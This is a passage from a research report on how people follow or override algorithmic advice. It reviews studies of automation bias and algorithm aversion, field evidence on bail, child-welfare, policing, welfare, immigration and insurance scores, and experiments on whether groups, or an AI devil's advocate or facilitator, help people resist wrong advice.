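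Other comparisons between machine and human advisers have had mixed results. Logg, Minson and Moore (2019) found that people gave the same advice more weight when they thought it came from an algorithm, a tendency they called algorithm appreciation. In Horowitz and Kahn's survey, the result depended on how the researchers described the adviser. People switched most often for a human analyst with "extensive testing and training", but when the adviser was described as still in training, they switched more often for the AI. In three experiments on public-sector decisions in the Netherlands, Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (2023) found that participants were no more likely to follow an algorithm than a human expert.

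In some situations, people follow advice too readily whatever its source, and labelling the advice as AI sometimes increases this tendency. Together, these studies do not support the idea that people are especially prone to defer to machines.

### Rejecting good advice

People can also reject algorithms irrationally. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015), who introduced the term "algorithm aversion", found that people who had watched a statistical model make forecasts were less willing to rely on it than people who had not, even when they had seen it beat a human forecaster. Seeing mistakes seems to reduce people's trust in an algorithm more than their trust in a person.

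Rejecting correct advice can be as deadly as following wrong advice. Kahn and colleagues give the example of the USS Vincennes, an American warship that shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. By their account, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected that identification.

The rate of such rejection also depends on how it is counted. Kahn and colleagues report "algorithm aversion" in about 45 per cent of trials among both cadets and civilians, far above their rates of automation bias. But the number of trials matches the total number of easier rounds with AI advice, including those in which the person agreed with the AI from the start. Much of the 45 per cent therefore seems to come from people who gave the right answer, received the same answer from the AI and kept it. Campagner and colleagues' studies provide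 a cleaner figure. Doctors who began with a wrong answer kept it about two-thirds of the time when the AI had the right one.

A doctor who rejects correct AI advice is not necessarily averse to algorithms. A doctor who sees what looks like a clear fracture on an X-ray has a reason to keep that diagnosis whoever disagrees, and will sometimes be wrong. The rejection would show aversion to algorithms only if the doctor would have accepted the same correction from a colleague.

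Selective adherence is harder to detect, because a person who follows only advice that suits their existing views can still have a normal override rate. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc tested for it by varying whether the advice matched ethnic stereotypes. In one of their experiments, participants were more likely to follow advice that matched the stereotypes, whether it came from an algorithm or a person. The pattern did not appear among civil servants tested shortly after a scandal over discriminatory fraud checks on Dutch families receiving childcare benefits. The scandal may have made officials more alert to this kind of bias, at least for a time. Selective adherence is a problem for an influence cap because a person can have full control of a decision and still use the system mainly to confirm a prejudice.

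### What makes people defer or resist

People rely on advice more when a task is hard. In Horowitz and Kahn's survey, participants switched their answers about 3.5 percentage points more often in the difficult rounds, which gave them less time and hid more of the aircraft. This can be sensible, because advice is more useful to people who cannot see the answer themselves, but they are also less able to notice when the advice is wrong.

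The evidence on time pressure alone is inconsistent. *Stuck on Suggestions* cites one study in which people relied more on automation when short of time and another in which they relied on it less. One possible reason is that consulting advice also takes time, so a person in a hurry may either accept it without checking or ignore it.

Confidence has a more predictable effect. Participants in the nine-country survey who got every practice round wrong switched after AI advice more than 25 per cent of the time, while those with perfect practice scores switched 18 per cent of the time. *Stuck on Suggestions* also reports that less experienced physicians were more likely to revise a diagnosis when a computer disagreed. But confidence protects people only to the extent that it is justified, because a confident reviewer with poor judgement would also reject corrections that a less confident one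 would accept.

Knowing about AI has a less obvious effect. Horowitz and Kahn combined participants' knowledge of AI, experience with it and familiarity with it into a single score. The probability of switching after AI advice was 20 per cent for people with the lowest scores, 25 per cent for those in the middle and 16 per cent for those at the top. They compare this pattern to the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate how much they know. The result for the highest scores rests on few people, since only 25 of some 9,000 participants answered both factual questions about AI correctly. In the Greek experiment, the AI label had a clear effect only on teachers who considered themselves good with technology, although the difference between them and the other teachers was uncertain. Choosing the most enthusiastic users as reviewers therefore looks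 unwise.

People's attitudes to AI also seem to matter. Beck and colleagues had surveyed 1,230 of their participants a week earlier, and those with a more favourable view of AI missed more of its errors. Sceptics were more accurate overall, although they also rejected more correct figures. In another experiment, reported in *Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition*, people who accepted more of an AI's biased advice also rated it as more helpful. These correlations cannot show which came first, because people who like AI may check it less, and people who miss its errors may like it more as a result.

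Beck and colleagues found no sign that first impressions had a strong effect. Half of their participants saw three wrong figures at the start and the other half saw three right ones, but both groups treated the later figures in much the same way. This does not necessarily contradict Dietvorst and colleagues, because their participants learned how the model had performed, whereas people checking emissions tables in Beck's study may not have noticed the early mistakes. Beck and colleagues also cite an earlier study in which people relied on a system more, and made more errors, when they saw its strengths before its weaknesses.

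Incentives have had surprisingly little effect. Beck and colleagues offered half of their participants a 75-pence bonus for finishing in the most accurate tenth, and it made no difference. The sum was small, and most people could not expect to win it. Mosier and colleagues tried to make pilots feel accountable for their performance, which also had no significant effect. Pilots who already felt accountable were more likely to double-check the automation and less likely to make errors, but they may have been more careful people anyway. If feeling accountable did make the difference, an organisation needs more than a rule that makes reviewers formally accountable.

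### Can paid volunteers stand in for professionals?

Many of these experiments recruited students or online workers. In a 2025 University of Washington experiment on hiring, for example, online participants acting as recruiters tended to adopt the racial preferences that researchers had built into an AI's recommendations. The experiment does not show whether working recruiters would do the same.

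Some evidence suggests that professionals are better at resisting wrong advice. Ziadeh and Knoche (2025), in *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks*, reviewed user studies of AI advice and counted nine that found automation bias and four that did not. Those four all tested experts on tasks from their own field. Of the studies that found the bias, five used workers from Amazon's Mechanical Turk platform on matters in which they had no stake, such as whether a criminal would reoffend. Two used people with relevant training on unfamiliar work, such as medical students labelling articles by topic. Three used experts on their own kind of task and found much weaker evidence of bias.

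The pattern is suggestive, but it rests on very few studies, and the three groups add up to ten rather than nine. Many of the studies that found bias also asked people to predict the future, which is harder than judging something in front of them, so Ziadeh and Knoche cannot separate the effect of who took part from the effect of the task.

Their explanation is that online workers earn more by finishing quickly and so have little incentive to check. This fits poorly with the emissions experiment. Its participants spent an average of nearly a minute on each table, and some wrote to the researchers to say they found the work interesting. Their accuracy also varied greatly between tables, which would not happen if they had clicked through without reading. They did well where careful reading was enough but badly where they needed to know the accounting rules, which lack of knowledge explains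 better than lack of effort. If so, volunteers' results are a reasonable guide to how professionals handle simple checks, but probably overstate how often professionals miss technical errors.

Experts also follow wrong advice. The pilots who shut down a working engine were doing their own job, and the Greek teachers had the correct answers listed in front of them. Qazi and colleagues (2025) gave physicians advice from a language model, with deliberate errors for a randomly chosen half. The errors made their diagnoses less accurate, even though all of the physicians had been trained to use AI. Professionals can also give advice too little weight. Logg and colleagues found that experienced forecasters relied on algorithmic advice less than lay people did, and that this made them less accurate.

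Experiments with volunteers may understate how much professionals defer, because volunteers have nothing to lose by rejecting the advice. A judge who releases someone against a tool's recommendation may be held responsible if that person commits another crime. For similar reasons, some of the surveyed Canadian judges and lawyers preferred to use tools they distrusted. Online experiments don't reproduce that pressure, or the habits that form over months of working with the same score, so evidence about these effects has to come from courts and agencies that use such tools.

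## What happens to advisory scores in courts, public agencies and insurers?

Officials who are allowed to reject a computer's score do so at very different rates. Job-centre clerks in Poland changed fewer than one in 100 of the profiles that software assigned to unemployed people, while judges in Utah went against a bail recommendation in about half of their cases. Override rates alone cannot show whether the officials were right, so the more informative field studies compare similar cases with and without the score, or look at what happened after the decision.

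### Bail decisions with and without a score

Soon after an arrest in the United States, a judge or other court officer decides whether the person can go home until trial. The court may release the person on a promise to return, or it may demand cash bail, a deposit that some people cannot pay. Many courts receive a risk score. The best studied is the Public Safety Assessment (PSA), which scientists developed with funding from the foundation Arnold Ventures. It uses a person's age and eight facts about their criminal history to rate, from 1 to 6, the risk that they will miss a court date and the risk of a new arrest. It also has a warning flag for violence. Local rules turn these ratings into a recommendation, which the court may ignore.

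Dane County in Wisconsin and four counties in Utah let researchers test the PSA by hiding it in about half the cases. In Dane County, staff printed the score only if the case number ended in an even digit, according to *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020). The commissioners who made the decisions there also read a police account of the arrest and sometimes heard from a defence lawyer about the person's job and family. Judges in Utah decided from the file alone, without a hearing.

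The table compares the two trials. The Dane County figures come from the interim data in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024), and the Utah figures from *Triage Score* (Imai, Shin and colleagues, 2026).

| | Dane County (1,891 cases) | Utah (9,855 cases) |
|---|---|---|
| PSA recommended against release without cash bail | 36% | 35% |
| Court refused release without cash bail, score hidden | 25% | 82% |
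| Court refused release without cash bail, score shown | 26% | 76% |
| Decision went against the recommendation, score hidden | 30% | 58% |
| Decision went against the recommendation, score shown | 24% | 52% |

Showing the score made decisions match it about six percentage points more often in both places. In Dane County, commissioners' decisions matched the recommendation in 70 per cent of cases even when they could not see it.

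The PSA's recommendations were harsher than the commissioners' decisions in Dane County and far more lenient than the judges' decisions in Utah. When the PSA recommended release in Utah, judges demanded cash bail about 72 per cent of the time if they saw the recommendation and 80 per cent of the time if they did not.

In Dane County the overall use of cash bail hardly changed, but the score did affect who had to pay. *Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF* (Danser, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) reports the final results. Among people with a rearrest rating of 5, commissioners released 58 per cent without cash bail when the score was hidden and 45 per cent when they could see it.

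None of this had a detectable effect on what happened afterwards. Police rearrested 28 per cent of people in cases with a score and 27 per cent in those without one, a difference that chance could easily produce. The researchers also found no effect on missed court dates, days in jail or racial fairness. Danser and colleagues suggest two reasons. The score separated risky from safe defendants poorly in Dane County, where people with high ratings missed court only slightly more often than people with low ones. Bail itself may also have had little effect, since they estimate that it would change the behaviour of only about 5 per cent of those arrested. If so, even perfect advice could not have improved these outcomes much.

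Before the results of its randomised trial were available, Dane County decided to print the Public Safety Assessment (PSA) score for every eligible defendant in custody from 3 January 2020 (Clark-Bernhardt, 2019, memo, *End of randomization on PSA used during pre-trial initial appearance*). Four years later the county's justice council heard that the tool had made no difference, but its *2024 Year in Review* (Dane County Community Justice Council) still describes the PSA as in use, with commissioners free to disregard it. According to Imai and colleagues, dozens of American jurisdictions were giving the PSA to judges in June 2026.

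### Do judges' overrides make decisions better?

The largest study of this question found that most judges would have done better to follow the algorithm. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) examined 37,855 bail cases that 62 judges decided in a large mid-Atlantic city between October 2016 and March 2020. The city had built its own risk score, which recommended detention in 16 per cent of cases. Judges rejected 18 per cent of its recommendations overall, including about 12 per cent of those to release and more than half of those to detain.

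It is hard to tell whether those overrides helped, because nobody can observe what a detained person would have done if released. Angelova and colleagues studied a court whose rota assigned judges to cases more or less at random, so lenient and strict judges saw similar defendants. They could therefore use the behaviour of people released by lenient judges to estimate how those detained by strict judges would have behaved.

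They then compared each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate. If a judge released 80 per cent of defendants, the algorithm would have released the 80 per cent with the lowest predicted risk. A judge who was more lenient than the algorithm but ranked defendants in the same order would match it, so any difference comes from disagreement about who is risky.

At the judges' own release rates, their discretion raised the share of released people who missed court or were arrested again by 2.4 percentage points, or 15 per cent. Nine in ten judges did worse than the algorithm, and nearly 70 per cent of judges made overrides that were no better than random. The remaining tenth, only about six judges, beat the algorithm on both accuracy and fairness.

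The better and weaker judges had similar experience and politics, though the weaker ones were more likely to have worked in law enforcement. Both groups overrode the algorithm about equally often in similar-looking cases, but they differed in how they used information it lacked. In a survey, the better judges gave more weight to mental health, drug problems and money, and the weaker judges to demographic factors such as race. The weaker judges also detained more low-risk defendants after handling an unrelated case in which someone on pretrial release had been arrested for a serious violent crime, with no detectable effect on misconduct.

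The Dane County trial seems to show the opposite. Ben-Michael and colleagues found that showing judges the PSA did not make their decisions more accurate, and that following it in every case would have made them worse, mainly by imposing cash bail on people who would have behaved well without it.

Several differences could explain this. The mid-Atlantic city's score predicted misconduct about as well as more sophisticated algorithms, while Dane County's score hardly distinguished between people. Dane County commissioners could hear about a person's circumstances, whereas judges in the city usually decided from a written report before a hearing of less than five minutes. The two studies also define a good decision differently. Ben-Michael and colleagues count unnecessary bail as a mistake, so a harsh algorithm does badly even if it ranks people well. Angelova and colleagues hold the release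 rate fixed, so harshness doesn't affect their comparison.

Both definitions are reasonable, but they suit different questions. An official can improve on an algorithm by knowing more about a case, or by correcting a threshold the designers set too high. The second kind of override needs no special insight, and the agency could get the same result by changing the threshold.

### Why judges follow or ignore the score

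In Kentucky, bail judges received an explicit recommendation with the risk score in some cases but not in others. Albright, in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, used this difference to separate the effect of the recommendation from that of the prediction. Adding a lenient recommendation increased lenient bail decisions by 30 to 40 per cent in borderline cases. Decisions changed even when the predictions did not, as McKay (2025) notes in *Who decides?*. Albright's explanation is that a recommendation gives judges some protection from blame, since they can point to official advice if a release goes wrong.

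*Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2024) found that judges facing a contested election became much more likely to follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants just before the vote, then soon returned to normal. Misconduct by defendants hardly changed, so public scrutiny made the judges more obedient to the algorithm without noticeably improving their decisions. The judges seem to have used the advice to protect themselves from blame, contrary to the assumption in some accounts of human oversight that officials who must answer to the public will check a machine's advice more carefully.

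The same wish to avoid blame can make judges ignore advice to be lenient. In *Assessing Risk Assessment in Action* (2018), Megan Stevenson, a law professor and economist, studied a 2011 Kentucky law that required courts to use risk assessments and favoured release for people with low or moderate scores. She reports that bail practice changed sharply at first, but releases rose only a little and judges gradually returned to their old habits.

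Pennsylvania introduced a risk tool for sentencing in 2020. *Ghosting the Machine* (2023) found that judges overwhelmingly ignored it, and described this as a form of professional resistance.

Averages also hide how much judges differ. RAND's *What Happens When Judges Follow the Recommendations of Pretrial Detention Risk Assessment* found that 15 per cent of judges followed recommendations to release less than 40 per cent of the time, while 22 per cent followed them more than 70 per cent of the time. The tool's influence on a defendant's case therefore depends heavily on the judge. Judges who departed from the advice often gave more weight than the tool did to criminal history and the seriousness of the charge. Many risk scores already include these factors, so a judge who gives them extra weight may be counting them twice.

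### Child-welfare staff who caught a faulty score

An accident in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, gave researchers a rare chance to see how officials respond to wrong scores at work. Staff at the county's child abuse and neglect hotline decide which reports to investigate. In August 2016 the county introduced the Allegheny Family Screening Tool, which condenses hundreds of items from public records into a score from 1 to 20. If the predicted risk that a child will be removed from home reaches 18, the tool labels the case a "mandatory screen-in". Staff can still decline to investigate, but only with a supervisor's approval.

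For a time, a database fault gave the tool zeros instead of some real values. Most of the errors were small, but some were large enough to add or remove the mandatory label. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) recalculated the scores staff should have seen and compared them with the ones staff saw. Their records ran from January 2015 to December 2017, so they could also see how staff had made decisions before the tool was introduced.

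The tool changed which families staff investigated. Before August 2016, they investigated 58 per cent of the cases that would have qualified for the mandatory label, and afterwards they investigated 71 per cent of such cases. The overall investigation rate stayed near 45 per cent, probably because the county investigates as many reports as it can.

But the staff did not always act on the mandatory label. They investigated 66 per cent of all cases that carried it, and 57 per cent of those that carried it by mistake. So they noticed some of the false alarms, but still acted on most of them. It is not known how many of these families they would have investigated without the label.

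Staff were much better at spotting scores that were too low. Among cases with a displayed score of 11 to 15, they investigated almost 60 per cent of those whose score should have been higher and about 30 per cent of the others. They investigated cases that should have carried the mandatory label at about the same rate whether the displayed score was high or low.

The investigators' findings support these choices. Among investigated families in the same 11-to-15 band, the county opened a case for more than half of those whose score was too low and 15 per cent of the rest. This is stronger evidence of good judgement than agreement with the recalculated score, which is only another prediction. It is still imperfect, because investigators themselves decided which families needed a case.

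De-Arteaga and colleagues think several features of the job helped. Staff heard the call and could open the original records, which still contained the information that the faulty tool had missed. They had also learned to make these decisions before the tool existed. That last advantage may be lost as staff change, because people who start with the score on their screen never have to learn the work without it. The study cannot test these explanations, since all the staff had much the same set-up.

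The county fixed the fault and introduced a second version of the tool in 2018, so these results cover roughly the first 17 months of its use. Staff rejected a third of the mandatory labels even though each rejection needed a supervisor's agreement, so making overrides harder does not always prevent them.

### Scores that officials almost never changed

Spain's police have used an advisory score on a much larger scale. The interior ministry launched VioGén in July 2007 to estimate the danger to women who report violence by a partner or former partner. Police complete a questionnaire, a formula turns the answers into a risk level, and the woman receives protection based on that level. At the lowest levels, officers occasionally check on her discreetly, according to AlgorithmWatch's *In Spain, the VioGén algorithm attempts to forecast gender violence*. Protection at the highest levels includes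 an alarm button.

Officers could raise the risk level by hand if they thought the danger was greater, but a 2014 study found that they kept the automatic result in 95 per cent of cases. Eticas, an organisation that audits algorithms, cited this figure in *The External Audit of the VioGén System* (2022) and concluded that officers were delegating their judgement to the system. In one place, the audit misreports the figure as 95 per cent of officers leaving the score unchanged. The study counted cases, not officers, and a few officers could have made many of the changes.

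The 95 per cent figure does not prove that officers delegate the decision to the formula, because police supply the answers from which it calculates the level. An officer who is worried about a woman may have influenced the result before seeing it. Settling the question would require data on what happened to women after officers changed the level and after they left it unchanged. The government had not released comprehensive data on the system's effectiveness by August 2024 and had refused to open the algorithm to outside auditors, according to *An algorithm told police she was safe. Then her husband killed her* (The Star, 2024). Eticas had to audit the system without the official data, using published research and interviews with women and their lawyers.

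VioGén is still in use, but *Instrucción 1/2025* (Secretaría de Estado de Seguridad, 2025) replaced the 2019 rules and moved the police to a new platform, VioGén-2, from 30 June 2025. By then the old system had produced more than 7.1 million assessments for over 831,500 women. Under the new rules, police must also alert judges and prosecutors to cases that could turn lethal. In June 2026 the Balearic Islands agreed to connect their own services to the system, under the *Convenio entre la Secretaría de Estado de Seguridad del Ministerio del Interior* (Boletín Oficial del Estado, 2026).

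The ministry's statistics for May 2026, *Datos estadísticos* (2026), list four risk levels, from low to extreme, and state that the protective measures attached to each are compulsory. An officer who accepts the level therefore also sets the minimum protection the woman will get. This guarantees those measures to every woman at a given level, but it also makes an error in the level more serious.

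In March 2026 Madrid's regional government asked for a review of the new system's risk rules because three of the last four women killed in the region had been rated low risk (Comunidad de Madrid, 2026). Four deaths are too few to measure the system's accuracy, and when a system places most women at the lowest level, some killings will occur among them. The deaths do show the harm an omission error can do when the risk level determines how closely the police monitor a case.

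Poland's system for unemployed people had an even lower override rate. From 2014, job centres interviewed each person who registered, and software used the answers to place them in one of three profiles, which determined what help they could get. People in the third profile had very few options. Clerks could change the result but did so in 0.58 per cent of cases, according to labour ministry data reported in *Profiling the Unemployed in Poland* (2015) by the Panoptykon Foundation, a Polish digital rights group. The foundation attributed this to clerks' lack of time, fear of trouble with supervisors and belief that the computer was objective.

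As with VioGén, clerks entered the answers themselves, and some could have adjusted an answer to get the profile they wanted. The records would then list them as having accepted the software's result. In 2018, Poland's Constitutional Tribunal ruled that the rules on what data the profiling used had to be set by statute rather than ministerial regulation. The system ended in 2019. The ruling did not settle whether clerks were able to change a profile in practice.

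### When rejecting the score takes more work

Agencies can make an advisory score harder to reject, without changing anyone's formal powers, by requiring more work from officials who disagree with it than from those who agree. The UK Home Office's Identify and Prioritise Immigration Cases (IPIC) tool recommends cases for officials to act on, including those of people who may face removal from the country. The campaign group Privacy International obtained documents about the tool through freedom of information requests, and the *Guardian* reported on them in November 2024. According to the training material, officials can accept a recommendation by clicking a button, but to reject one they have to write an explanation and select reasons.

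The documents show how the form works, but Privacy International's claim that officials will end up rubber-stamping the recommendations is an inference from the form's design. The Home Office replied that IPIC is a rules-based tool for organising work and does not make decisions, and that an official reviews every recommendation. In August 2025 Privacy International complained to the Information Commissioner's Office, the UK's data protection regulator.

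Officials may override a score less often when doing so takes extra work. In a study by Beck and colleagues, people made fewer corrections when they had to type in the correct figure to reject the AI's. But Allegheny County's staff often rejected a label even when this meant going to a supervisor. They had a phone call and the original records to support their judgement, and a child could die if they missed a case. An official with a long queue of files and little information beyond the recommendation may be less willing to make the effort.

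Written reasons also help managers see why officials disagree with the tool and find faults in it. But requiring reasons only for disagreement favours the tool. An agency could remove this imbalance by asking for a short reason whether officials accept or reject the advice, or by also asking for reasons in a random sample of acceptances. Both would take up staff time, which agencies usually buy the tool to save.

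### When managers measure agreement

Employers can also judge staff by how closely they follow the score. The best-known example involves nH Predict, a tool from UnitedHealth Group's subsidiary naviHealth. It estimates how long an older patient will need care in a nursing home or rehabilitation centre after leaving hospital. UnitedHealth, the largest health insurer in the United States, used it for people in Medicare Advantage, the private version of the public insurance scheme for older Americans.

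In November 2023 the health news site STAT reported, from internal documents and interviews with former employees, that managers had told staff to keep patients' stays within 3 per cent of the tool's estimate, and later within 1 per cent. On a predicted stay of 20 days, 1 per cent is less than five hours. Employees who missed the target risked discipline or dismissal. If the report is accurate, staff had little freedom to depart from an estimate that was officially advisory.

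A target of this kind also makes the override rate useless as a check. Staff who disagree with an estimate have a reason to hide their disagreement, so a high agreement rate would measure the target's effect on staff rather than the quality of the estimates.

Families of patients sued UnitedHealth the same month, in a case named after Gene Lokken, a patient who had died. They allege that the company used the tool in place of doctors' judgement and knew that it had a 90 per cent error rate. That figure comes from the share of appealed refusals that were reversed. It cannot be read as the error rate for all patients, because very few appeal, and those who do probably have stronger cases. With so few appeals, many wrong refusals could also have gone uncorrected.

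UnitedHealth says the suit has no merit. The company describes nH Predict as a guide that helps staff and families plan care, and says coverage decisions follow the government's criteria and the terms of the patient's plan. In February 2025 a federal judge in Minnesota dismissed several claims but allowed those for breach of contract and breach of good faith to proceed. The judge did not decide whether the tool had determined anyone's care.

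The dispute is therefore partly about how much a formal description of the process shows about how decisions are made in practice. UnitedHealth's account and STAT's could both be correct, since an employee may sign every decision under the proper criteria and still know that a decision far from the estimate will count against them.

### When a statute removes the discretion

Louisiana's prisons use a tool called TIGER (Targeted Interventions to Greater Enhance Re-entry) to rate the risk that a prisoner will reoffend after release. Parole boards used to be able to consider the rating along with everything else they knew about a prisoner. Since August 2024, under legislation passed that year, only prisoners rated low risk can go before the board.

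In April 2025, ProPublica and Verite News reported that Calvin Alexander, a nearly blind 70-year-old, had lost his chance of a hearing because the tool rated him a moderate risk. The score is based on facts that prisoners cannot change, such as their work history before prison and their age at first arrest. Good conduct and courses completed in prison do not lower it. Critics say this is unfair and affects Black prisoners most, because such facts partly reflect poverty and policing. The investigation established how the law works, but measuring the size of any racial effect would require data on scores and outcomes by race.

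Governor Jeff Landry, who called the special session that produced the law, defended the wider package of sentencing changes as a way to protect the public and be honest with victims about how long offenders would serve. Those are reasons to release fewer people, but they don't explain why a score should decide who gets a hearing, since the board could already refuse parole to anyone it considered dangerous.

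Board members still decide every case that reaches them. They can refuse to release people the tool has passed, but they can no longer release anyone it has excluded. This is the reverse of Michigan's flag-only rule, because in Louisiana the software makes the adverse decisions and people review only the favourable ones. The tool is now decisive for a prisoner with a moderate score, although its output did not change and nobody on the board chose to defer to it.

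## Do groups resist automated advice better than individuals?

Two experiments that compared groups with individuals found that groups were no better at resisting wrong automated advice, and in one of them the groups followed it more often. Organisations often give a decision to a committee, or ask for a second signature, in the hope that one person will catch what another misses. Two people who each overlook a computer's error 30 per cent of the time will both overlook it only 9 per cent of the time if they check separately, but people who work together seldom do.

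### A second person in the cockpit

*Automation bias and errors* (Skitka, 2000) reports that two-person crews were as likely as people working alone to miss events that an automated aid failed to announce, and as likely to follow its wrong instructions. Skitka's report to NASA gives the details of what appears to be the same experiment. In it, 48 students flew alone and 96 flew in pairs, using the basic flight simulator from the earlier study of students and their unreliable aid. In each pair, the pilot steered and pressed the buttons, while the co-pilot helped watch the gauges and the map and also worked through multiplication problems.

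On average, participants missed 1.85 (31 per cent) of the six events that the aid failed to announce and followed 3.25 of its six wrong instructions. Having a partner made no significant difference to either figure. If two equally attentive people each missed 31 per cent of such events independently, both would miss only about 10 per cent of them. The co-pilots were probably less attentive than their partners because they also had sums to do, but second checkers in real organisations usually have other work too.

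Skitka also discusses social loafing, the tendency to make less effort in a group than alone. In an earlier experiment by Harkins and Szymanski, people tried to spot brief flashes on a screen, and groups of three made more than twice as many errors as people working alone. If each crew member expects the other to watch the gauges, both may watch less carefully than they would alone.

A separate simulation with professional pilots flying in pairs also found automation bias, but it had no solo pilots for comparison. Warning the students about the bias during training did help. They obeyed 2.59 of the six wrong instructions on average, compared with 3.84 for those with ordinary training, but missed just as many unannounced events.

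### Groups that discuss the advice

Discussion before a committee decides could bring out doubts that one person would keep quiet. Chiang, Lu and colleagues (2023) tested this with 326 American online workers in *Are Two Heads Better Than One in AI-Assisted Decision Making?*. Participants read short profiles of criminal defendants and predicted whether each would reoffend within two years. They also saw the prediction from COMPAS, a commercial risk tool that several US states have used. Ninety-three people decided alone. The others formed 92 groups of two or three, discussed each case in a chatroom and had to agree on an answer.

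| | Individuals | Groups |
|---|---|---|
| Agreed with COMPAS, all cases | 60% | 73% |
| Followed COMPAS when it was wrong | 53% | 68% |
| Rejected COMPAS when it was right | 37% | 24% |
| Made the correct prediction | 55% | 58% |

Groups followed COMPAS more often than individuals did, both when it was right and when it was wrong. COMPAS was right about only 57 per cent of these defendants, so the benefit and harm of following it more often nearly cancelled out. This left a difference in accuracy small enough to be due to chance. With a much better tool, the same behaviour would have made the groups clearly more accurate than the individuals.

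One reason for the extra deference may be that some groups used COMPAS to settle disagreements. In the chat logs, one member wrote, "Well I guess since we can't agree, let's just go with the machine." This matters most in pairs, which have no majority when they disagree, and 43 of the 92 groups were pairs. Suppose each member independently leaned towards COMPAS as often as the individuals followed it, groups of three went with their majority, and every divided pair went with COMPAS. The groups would then have followed it 65 per cent of the time when it was wrong and 77 per cent of the time when it was right. The actual figures were 68 and 76 per cent.

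This rough calculation cannot prove that tie-breaking was the cause, but it shows that group members may have trusted COMPAS no more than individuals did and only needed a way to settle their disagreement. A system that is formally only advisory can then end up deciding tied cases, which nobody intended. An organisation can avoid this by setting a rule beforehand for divided committees, such as referring the case to another person.

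Individuals were 14 percentage points less accurate about Black defendants than about White ones, while the gap for groups was under 2 points. Groups were also more confident than individuals when they correctly overruled COMPAS. Groups whose members differed in their habits of judgement in an earlier test relied on COMPAS less, but this did not make them more accurate.

Two features of the design weaken the comparison. Twenty-two of the people who decided alone were supposed to join a group but could not find partners, so the split was not fully random. Nobody in the main experiment worked without COMPAS, so we cannot tell how many of the errors its advice caused.

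A formal vote does not guarantee an AI system this much influence. In another experiment, two people and an AI formed a committee to rank three English essays, and the AI was allowed to discuss and vote on equal terms. Chiang, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing AI-Assisted Group Decision Making through LLM-Powered Devil's Advocate*, cite it as evidence that people give an AI member a secondary role because it cannot take a full part in the group's discussion. The participants still valued its opinions. The experiment was a "Wizard of Oz" study, in which a person behind the scenes plays some or all of the machine's part. Current language models follow a conversation far better than the systems of that time, so an AI member that can argue its case may get more attention.

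### AI that provokes disagreement

If groups agree with an AI model too easily, a second AI could be used to argue against it. Chiang and colleagues tested this in a 2024 experiment with 350 people in 120 groups. The groups again predicted reoffending, but the researchers had deliberately trained the model advising them without examples of Black defendants who had relatively few past offences. Its predictions were correct for 37.5 per cent of such defendants and 62.5 per cent of the others. Each participant made a prediction before seeing the model's, and the group decided by majority after a discussion.

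In most groups, a language model, GPT-3.5, acted as devil's advocate. It opposed either the risk model's prediction or the group's initial majority, and it either asked three questions at the start or took part throughout. Of these four versions, only the one that opposed the risk model throughout the discussion made groups significantly more accurate than groups without a devil's advocate. The evidence for this improvement is weak because the result barely passed the usual statistical threshold and was one of four tested. No version significantly reduced how often groups followed wrong predictions, even for the defendants on whom the risk model performed worst.

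One likely weakness of this devil's advocate is that it opposed every prediction, right or wrong, so its objections didn't help groups identify which predictions to doubt. It also had no information about the gap in the risk model's training. Some groups tired of its repetition. Those who argued with the most successful version performed best but rated their own performance lowest, so an organisation that relied on user feedback might well drop that version.

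A more promising approach is to use an AI that offers no answer. *LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making* (Córdova, Chiang and colleagues, November 2026) reports an experiment in which 138 groups of three chose the best of three job candidates. Each member saw only some of the facts, which pointed each of them towards a different candidate. A group could identify the best candidate only by pooling what its members knew. Groups often fail to do this because they spend their time on what everybody already knows.

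In two-thirds of the groups, GPT-5 followed the chat and, when it seemed useful, summarised the discussion, encouraged quiet members to speak, or raised an alternative if everyone seemed to be agreeing too quickly. It had no access to the ratings that showed which candidate was best. Of the 46 groups without GPT-5, 15 chose correctly, compared with 26 of 46 when it addressed the whole group and 26 of 46 when it wrote to members privately.

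A group counted as correct only if all three members chose the best candidate, and the facilitator also made groups far more likely to be unanimous, so some of the improvement may come from members going along with the others. But when the facilitator addressed everyone, groups shared more of the facts about the best candidate that only one member knew (2.3 out of a possible six, compared with 1.7 without the facilitator). This suggests that they also reasoned better.

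Restricting an AI system to facilitating a discussion is another way to cap its influence. As the experiment shows, the system still affects the outcome, but it never gives the group a recommendation that they could follow by mistake.

### Professional teams

Groups of online strangers have no shared expertise and little at stake. In *Better Together?*, Grimon and Mills (2025) studied child-protection staff in an American county, where teams of about five meet each weekday to decide which reports of abuse or neglect to investigate. For randomly selected families, the teams could consult a risk score similar to Allegheny County's.

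Access to the score reduced children's later hospital admissions for injury by 21 per cent, although the teams did not carry out more investigations overall or simply investigate more of the children with high scores. Judging by the teams' notes, it seems the score left them more time to discuss things it did not cover, such as recent changes in a family's circumstances. Grimon and Mills estimate that the teams with the score probably did better than the algorithm would have done alone.

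This trial is the best evidence that a group of professionals can use a score without deferring to it. It cannot show that working as a group was the reason, because no one in the trial decided alone. The tool improved equity more in larger teams, but the county did not assign staff to teams at random, so some other difference between the teams may explain that result.

Breast screening may be a case where a panel resists AI too much. In the Swedish ScreenTrustCAD trial, two radiologists and an AI system each examined the scans of 54,991 women. If any of the three flagged a scan, a consensus panel discussed it and decided whether to recall the woman for more tests, so the AI could not order a recall itself. *Human-AI Interaction in the ScreenTrustCAD Trial* (Dembrower, Crippa and colleagues, 2025) compared what happened to scans according to which of the three had flagged them.

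| Who flagged the scan | Scans discussed | Women recalled | Cancers among those recalled |
|---|---|---|---|
| One radiologist only | 1,858 | 263 (14.2%) | 9 (3.4%) |
| AI only | 1,886 | 86 (4.6%) | 19 (22%) |
| Both radiologists, not the AI | 629 | 360 (57.2%) | 9 (2.5%) |
| AI and one radiologist | 632 | 244 (38.6%) | 61 (25%) |
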